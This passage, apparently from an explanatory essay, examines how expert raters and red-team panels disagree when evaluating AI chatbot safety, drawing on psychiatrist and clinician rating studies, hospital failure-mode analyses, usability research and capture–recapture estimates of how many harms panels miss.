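Knowing the psychiatrists' subspecialties would not have helped predict who disagreed. A and C, whose overall averages were furthest apart (4.19 and 3.64), are both child and adolescent psychiatrists, although C also treats adults. B, who treats only adults, averaged 3.76. The three also differed in experience and in the kinds of therapy they practise, and with only one person of each kind, nobody can tell which difference mattered.

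The researchers deliberately chose psychiatrists with different backgrounds, so three others might agree more. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so some of the disagreement may come from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) describes a poll of more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The article gives no figures for the split, but the poll makes it less likely that the researchers picked three unusual people.

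### Six clinicians who mostly agreed

Clinicians can agree much better than this. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked whether clinicians would consistently apply the rubric of VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. The six clinicians were two psychologists, two counsellors and two family therapists, all employed by the American mental health company Spring Health.

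The researchers simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and language models playing users. One psychologist and two of the other clinicians independently rated each conversation on five dimensions:

- whether the chatbot noticed a possible risk
- whether it asked about the risk
- whether it guided the user to human help
- whether it was supportive
- whether it kept within the limits of an AI.

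For each dimension, the clinicians could rate the chatbot's behaviour as "best practice", "suboptimal" (flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone) or having "high potential for harm", or mark the dimension as irrelevant to the conversation. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the pooled Stanford ratings. The clinicians came from three professions but agreed far more than three psychiatrists did.

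Their remaining disagreements were sometimes extreme. In the most common kind, which made up 63 of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm". This may be partly because a single serious failure determined the rating for a whole dimension. If one clinician thought a crisis phone number was necessary and another didn't, their ratings could be at opposite ends of the scale.

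### Why the two groups differed

The rubric seems the most likely explanation. The VERA-MH clinicians filled in a form with 30 items about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. Clinicians can agree more easily on whether a chatbot asked a question than on how empathetic it was. The rubric also settled the issue that divided A and C, because it classes a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it is an AI as "suboptimal" with low potential for harm. A clinician who considers this omission dangerous can still apply the rule, so high agreement shows that people can follow the standard but doesn't show that they would have chosen it.

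Training probably explains less. Both groups practised beforehand. The VERA-MH clinicians also received feedback after every 30 conversations, but their alpha was already 0.81 on the first 30.

Sharing an employer may have helped, because colleagues may have learned the same procedures for suicidal patients. Spring Health employees also did most of the validation, and the company had an interest in showing that its test was reliable. Nina Vasan, a co-author of the Stanford study, also sits on the expert council that released VERA-MH with Spring Health, so the two studies do not come from rival groups.

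The VERA-MH task was narrower, but its subject, suicidal thoughts, was among those that most divided the Stanford psychiatrists. Those psychiatrists saw one answer to one message and had to guess who would read it. As B put it, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The VERA-MH clinicians had more context because they read whole conversations of up to 20 turns.

Some of the gap is also statistical. The VERA-MH ratings were spread over four categories, while many of the Stanford harm ratings were probably close to 5, and alpha is lower when ratings cluster. Nobody has yet had the same clinicians rate the same responses with both rubrics, which would separate the effect of the rubric from the other causes of the gap.

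### How a consensus rule removes harms

The rule for combining labels determines how disagreement affects an evaluation set. Suppose five dietitians rate the supermarket chatbot's answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous), and a 4 or 5 counts as harmful. The organiser keeps an item only if at least four of the five (80%) agree on whether the answer is harmful.

| The chatbot's answer | Ratings | Average | Under the 80% rule |
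|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests honey for a baby | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.8 | Kept as harmful |
| Suggests banana for a baby | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | Kept as harmless |
| Gives an adult a very salty soup recipe | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 | Kept as harmless |
| Gives a 15-year-old a daily calorie limit | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | Dropped |

Two of the dietitians have treated eating disorders and think any calorie limit is dangerous for a teenager who wants to lose weight. The other three think a moderate limit is better than whatever diet the teenager would find online. The 80% rule removes the item, and if it was the only one about eating disorders, the set no longer covers them. Averaging keeps the item but gives it the same score as the salty soup, which nobody considered dangerous.

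With three raters, an 80% agreement rule requires unanimity, because two out of three is only 67%. Bentley and colleagues did not use such a rule. Their three clinicians rated 90 conversations on five dimensions and were unanimous on 336 of the 450 items, so the rule would have dropped the other 114. On about 32 of those, one clinician saw best practice and another saw a high potential for harm.

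When a rule keeps only items that reach 80% agreement, a larger panel discards more of the disputed ones. Suppose 70% of all psychiatrists would call an answer harmful. A random panel of five has about a 56% chance of reaching 80% agreement either way, while a panel of 50 has about an 8% chance. The larger panel measures opinion more accurately, so its agreement is usually close to 70% and the item is dropped.

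Bentley and colleagues used the majority's rating, which kept every item but dropped the minority's view. They then tested automated judges against these ratings, so a judge whose rating matched that of the one clinician who had seen a serious danger would have counted as wrong.

### Keeping the disagreement, and what it costs

The most complete alternative is to publish every rater's labels, so that anyone can calculate a result by each rater's standard. In the example, two dietitians would say the chatbot failed on half of the answers, and three would say a quarter. A company that wants one number for comparing models will find this inconvenient and may choose the more flattering result. On a small panel, readers may be able to guess who gave which label, so members might become more cautious.

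Jafari and colleagues would go further and ask experts to state their general approach before they start rating, so that users of the data can see which approach produced which label. This takes little extra time, but it works only if experts know their own approach. The researchers identified the three approaches only after long interviews, and an expert who has just declared an approach may exaggerate it to be consistent.

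Reporting minority views is simpler. The organiser gives each item its majority label and, if anyone dissented, marks it as disputed and adds a sentence from the dissenters. Someone still has to read these notes, and a quarter of the VERA-MH ratings would carry one. Jafari and colleagues suggest that disagreement should trigger human review or more cautious behaviour by the chatbot. But they point out that a cautious chatbot may fail people who have little access to professional care if it breaks off a supportive conversation to refer them elsewhere.

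In adjudication, the raters explain their labels and try to settle the difference. This takes a lot of time. If three clinicians discussed each of the 114 divided VERA-MH ratings for five minutes, they would spend more than 28 working hours in total. Jafari and colleagues are also sceptical of adjudication because long discussions can produce conformity and a rater may have to abandon a defensible view.

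But adjudication can uncover a faulty question. A and C might have noticed within minutes that one scale covered both disclaimers and referrals. An organiser could therefore hold a short discussion of a few disputed items early on, fix the rubric, and have everyone rate the items again privately. If the raters still disagree, the organiser can record the item as unresolved, with each side's reasons.

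## What two panels find when they test the same thing

If nobody on a panel writes a prompt for a particular harm, the panel has no particular reason to suspect that its finished set is missing one. Rating disagreements are easier to notice, because the organiser can see when psychiatrists rate the same answer differently. A second panel that tests the same system separately can find some of the missed harms, and the overlap between the two panels' lists can be used to estimate roughly how many harms both missed. Organisers seldom repeat red-teaming exercises in this way, but researchers in hospitals, usability testing and software engineering have often compared people who did the same task separately.

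### Two hospital teams and two antibiotics

Hospitals use failure mode and effects analysis to look for accidents before they happen. A team maps the steps of a process and lists what could go wrong at each one. It scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, which the team uses to help decide what to fix first.

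Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had two teams from the same London hospital trust work in parallel to analyse the use of vancomycin and gentamicin in adult inpatients. Both antibiotics can damage the kidneys or hearing. Each team had seven members and met four times for 90 minutes, with the same ground rules and start and end points for the process. One team had two microbiologists, two pharmacists, a nurse, a risk manager and a laboratory manager. The other had a respiratory consultant, four pharmacists and two nurses.

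| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Listed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible failures | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Highest risk priority number | 168 | 576 | |
| Total for the 17 shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

Shebl gives the overlap in failures as 17%, but that is a share of a total that counts each shared failure twice, once per team. The teams listed 83 different failures and shared 20% of them. They had drawn very similar maps of how the hospital used the drugs, but still thought of mostly different things that could go wrong. Two panels that share a harm taxonomy could differ in the same way when they write prompts for it.

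The teams also disagreed about which failures mattered. One gave the risk of treating the wrong patient a priority number of 12, and the other gave it 168. For the shared failures, the severity and detectability scores differed significantly, while the difference in probability scores fell just short of significance. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. If the hospital had fixed every failure that scored at least 168, it would have fixed three from the first team's list and 34 from the second's.

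Multiplying the scores exaggerates such differences. If one team scores 1.6 times as high as another on all three scales, its products are about four times as high, which is roughly the gap between the totals for the shared failures. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different scoring procedures could rank the same failures differently, and suggested that teams agree on scores through discussion. But both of Shebl's teams reached their scores by consensus and still differed, so agreement within a team doesn't necessarily bring its scores closer to another team's.

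Shebl suspects that the teams' membership influenced their results. The team with the laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews. This seems plausible, but two teams with the same job titles would also have produced different lists. Comparing one pair of teams cannot show how much of the difference came from their professions.

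Both teams missed some failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. The fourteen professionals had listed 83 ways the treatment could go wrong, but nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses. A consultant who reviewed the lists also noticed that they left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

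### The evaluator effect

Usability researchers look for features of a product that confuse its users or slow them down. They have known since the 1990s that different evaluators find different problems in the same product, which they call the evaluator effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen's *The evaluator effect* (2003) reviews eleven studies, in which the average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect appeared among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems.

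The results differ partly because each evaluator tests the product in their own way, but evaluators also disagree when they watch the same events. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. The evaluators found 93 problems in total. Only 20% of these appeared on every evaluator's list, and 46% appeared on just one.

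The usual measure is "any-two agreement", the number of problems that two evaluators both found divided by the number that at least one of them found. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collects 33 such figures, with a median of 27%. It gives a median of 59% for studies in which all evaluators watched the same users, but the ten figures it marks as coming from those studies have a median of about 51%. The median of the other 23 is 17%, close to the hospital teams' 20%.

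Panels that write prompts are like the evaluators in these 23 less controlled comparisons, because each panel has its own conversations with the chatbot. Panels that label a fixed set of responses are more like evaluators who all watch the same video. So two panels will probably overlap less in the harms they think of than in the responses they flag.

Evaluators agree only somewhat more about serious problems than about problems in general. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 experienced professionals analysed recorded sessions in two groups. On average, each reported about a third of the problems that their group found. For problems that at least one person in the group considered serious or critical, the averages were 50% and 40%. When several people reported the same problem, one rated it critical and another rated it minor 24% of the time in one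 group and 30% in the other. An organiser who kept only the harms that one panel considered severe would still lose many that another panel would have kept.

All these figures depend on someone deciding when two descriptions refer to the same problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008) had 50 novice evaluators match their problems, alone and in teams, and ten experts match the same problems independently. Overall agreement was similar across the methods, but the matchers disagreed fundamentally about which problems were alike. Some matches in the hospital comparison were generous. Shebl matched "not checking" the results of a bacterial culture with not sending a sample for one, and matched one team's single failure about writing prescriptions with three of the other's. A stricter reader would have counted fewer than 17 shared failures.

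### How much extra members add

If evaluators miss different things, adding more of them should help, and a simple formula predicts by how much. Let p be the probability that one member finds a given harm. That member misses it with probability 1 − p, and k members who work independently all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected share of harms that the panel finds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

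With p = 0.3, one member finds 30% of the harms, three find 66%, five find 83% and ten find 97%. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this curve to eleven usability studies, and most of the fits were very good. The value of p ranged from 0.12 for a large office program to 0.58 for one group of experts, so no panel size suits every task.

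The formula also gives only an average. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) describes a test with 60 users, from whom the researcher repeatedly drew random groups of five. Some groups revealed 99% of the known problems and others only 55%. With groups of ten, the lowest share was 80%. An organiser who convenes one small panel cannot tell whether it has found nearly all the problems or only about half.

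The formula also treats members as interchangeable, which is a more serious problem for mixed panels. Nielsen (2000) warned that it holds only for comparable users, and his earlier data with Landauer show why. Three groups had evaluated the same telephone banking system. On average, a person without usability training found 22% of the problems, a usability specialist 41%, and someone who also specialised in this kind of system 60%. The fitted curve for the untrained group levelled off at 12 problems, while the curves for both groups of specialists levelled off at 16. If those curves are right, adding more untrained people would not have uncovered the last four problems.

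The same thing can happen when two professions know about different harms. Suppose a chatbot can cause ten clinical harms and ten legal ones. A clinician finds each clinical harm with probability 0.4 and each legal harm with probability 0.05, and a lawyer's probabilities are reversed. Everyone works independently.

| Panel | Clinical harms found | Legal harms found | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
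| Six clinicians | 9.5 | 2.6 | 12.2 |
| Five clinicians, one lawyer | 9.3 | 5.4 | 14.6 |
| Four clinicians, two lawyers | 8.8 | 7.1 | 15.9 |
| Three clinicians, three lawyers | 8.1 | 8.1 | 16.3 |
| Twelve clinicians | 10.0 | 4.6 | 14.6 |

(The figures are expected values, and rounding affects some totals.)

The six clinicians find 10 × (1 − 0.6⁶) clinical harms and 10 × (1 − 0.95⁶) legal ones. On the evenly mixed panel, three members each miss any given harm with probability 0.6 and the other three with probability 0.95, so the panel finds 1 − 0.6³ × 0.95³ of the harms, or about 81%.

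Each member, whether clinician or lawyer, finds 22.5% of the harms on average. With that average, the formula predicts that any panel of six will find 15.7 harms. This is much too high for the six clinicians, who keep finding the same clinical harms, and slightly too low for the evenly mixed panel, whose clinicians and lawyers find harms the other group tends to miss. Replacing one of the six clinicians with a lawyer adds as many harms as doubling the number of clinicians. It would take about twenty clinicians to find as many harms as the evenly mixed panel.

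However, each lawyer on a mixed panel takes a place that a clinician could have filled. If 18 of the 20 harms were clinical, six clinicians would find 17.7 and the evenly mixed panel would find 16.3. The two panels do about equally well when 16 of the harms are clinical. Organisers rarely know the proportion of clinical harms beforehand, and a panel of clinicians would probably underestimate the number of legal ones. The table also assumes that members don't influence each other, but people who talk while listing ideas tend to produce fewer.

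### Assigned roles and meetings in software inspection

Software engineers have tried to create such differences by giving reviewers different instructions instead of recruiting different people. In a software inspection, several people look for defects in the same document or program. Basili and colleagues (1996) had professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center read requirements documents from an assigned perspective, such as a tester's, a designer's or a user's. Teams that combined these perspectives covered significantly more defects than teams whose members read in their usual way.

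This could have happened because the roles led readers to different defects, or because any detailed instructions would have made them read more carefully. When Regnell, Runeson and Thelin tried the same idea with students in Sweden, the defects that readers detected did not differ significantly between perspectives. Their result favours the second explanation, although students may have too little experience of the roles to read differently. Assigning a role is much cheaper than recruiting someone who holds it, which is also the appeal of simulated personas. But if the supermarket asks an engineer to read as a dietitian, the engineer will still need to know what a dietitian knows about honey.

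Inspection researchers also questioned the meeting where readers traditionally pooled their findings. Votta (1993) found that meetings at a large telecommunications company added only a few per cent to the defects readers had already found alone. Porter and Johnson (1997) compared two experiments they had run separately, and in both, groups that met found no more defects overall than people who worked alone and had their lists combined. Meetings were better at weeding out false alarms. Members of a red team could therefore list harms separately and meet only to decide which ones are real, provided a majority can't throw out a harm that only one member understands.

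### Estimating what both panels missed

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software researchers borrowed this method, called capture–recapture, and treated the defects each inspector found as a catch. The method works the same way with two panels if the harms each panel finds are treated as a catch.

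Suppose panel A finds 40 harms, panel B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Panel B found 12 of panel A's 40 harms, or 30%. If it found the same share of all the harms that exist, its 30 harms are 30% of the total, and the total is 100. In general, if the panels find n₁ and n₂ harms and share m, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Together, the panels found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different harms, which leaves about 42 that neither found. A common correction for small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1, lowers the estimated total to 97.

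Even if all the method's assumptions hold, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 65 to 129 around that figure. How the facilitator matches harms between the lists matters at least as much. If the facilitator counted 15 pairs as the same harm instead of 12, the estimated total would fall to 80, with 25 unseen. With nine pairs, it would rise to 133, with 72 unseen. The facilitator should therefore decide what counts as a match before comparing the lists, and have a second person match them independently.

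The method assumes that a harm's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Easy harms break this assumption because both panels find them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Specialised panels have the opposite effect. Each finds harms the other tends to miss, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The twenty clinical and legal harms from the earlier example show both effects.

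| Panels compared | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clinicians and three other clinicians | 9.3 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 20 |
| Three clinicians and three lawyers | 9.3 | 2.2 | 38.4 | 20 |
| Two panels, each with three clinicians and three lawyers | 16.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 20 |

The two groups of clinicians find 12.2 different harms between them. The estimate puts the number they missed at about one, but it is nearly eight, almost all of them legal. The clinicians and lawyers together find 16.3 harms and miss fewer than four, but the estimate is 22. The estimate is right for the two mixed panels only because every harm in the example is equally easy for them to find, which is never true of real harms.

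A similar problem arose when researchers tried to count citations in a body of text by two methods, one that looked for labels and one that looked for names. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), writers need only one way to cite something, so the methods found fewer citations in common than independent methods would have, which inflated the estimate. False matches to names inflated it further. Prompts that describe no real harm would likewise inflate a red team's estimate. If eight of panel A's 40 harms turned out not to be real, and none of the eight was on panel B's list, removing them would lower the estimated total from 100 to 80.

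The formula gives an estimate of 147 possible failures in the hospital study (50 × 50 ÷ 17), which would mean the two teams missed 64 of them, or 44%. In the incident reports, nine of 22 incidents, or 41%, were of types that neither team had listed. The two percentages are probably close by luck, because the first is a share of failure types and the second is a share of incidents, seven of which were of a single unlisted type. Still, both suggest that the teams missed a good deal.

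### Applying the estimate to prompts

Researchers have used capture–recapture in evaluating language models, but apparently not yet on the prompts that red-teamers write. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) mentions a study that used it to estimate how complete a language model's security audit was, treating each angle of the audit as a separate catch. Another study applied it to errors that language models had found in labelled data, but its ranges, though valid, were too wide to be more useful than a simple count of the errors found. Theodoro also points out that the estimate always depends on an assumption about how the lists are related, which cannot be tested with the data.

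Red-teaming studies that report coverage tend to measure it against a list of threat categories. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, scores coverage by how many of six categories an automated attacker triggers. This lets researchers compare attackers, but an attacker could get a perfect score and still miss every harm outside those six categories.

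An organiser with only one panel can still look for signs of missing harms if the panel's members first work alone. In the office program that Nielsen and Landauer examined, 15 users revealed 145 problems, 76 of which were each revealed by only one user. The large number of problems revealed only once suggested that more users would reveal others, and the fitted curve put the total at about 166. Similarly, if most of the harms on a panel's combined list come from one member each, the panel has probably not found them all.

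An organiser who has recruited twelve people could also split them into two mixed panels of six and keep the panels apart until both have finished their lists. This would cost little more than running one panel, and the organiser could still use every prompt. A small overlap between the lists would be a good reason to keep looking, but a large one would be weaker evidence that the search is complete, especially if the panels have similar members. Two panels of engineers could list the same harms for the supermarket's chatbot and both miss the risk from honey because none of them knows about it.
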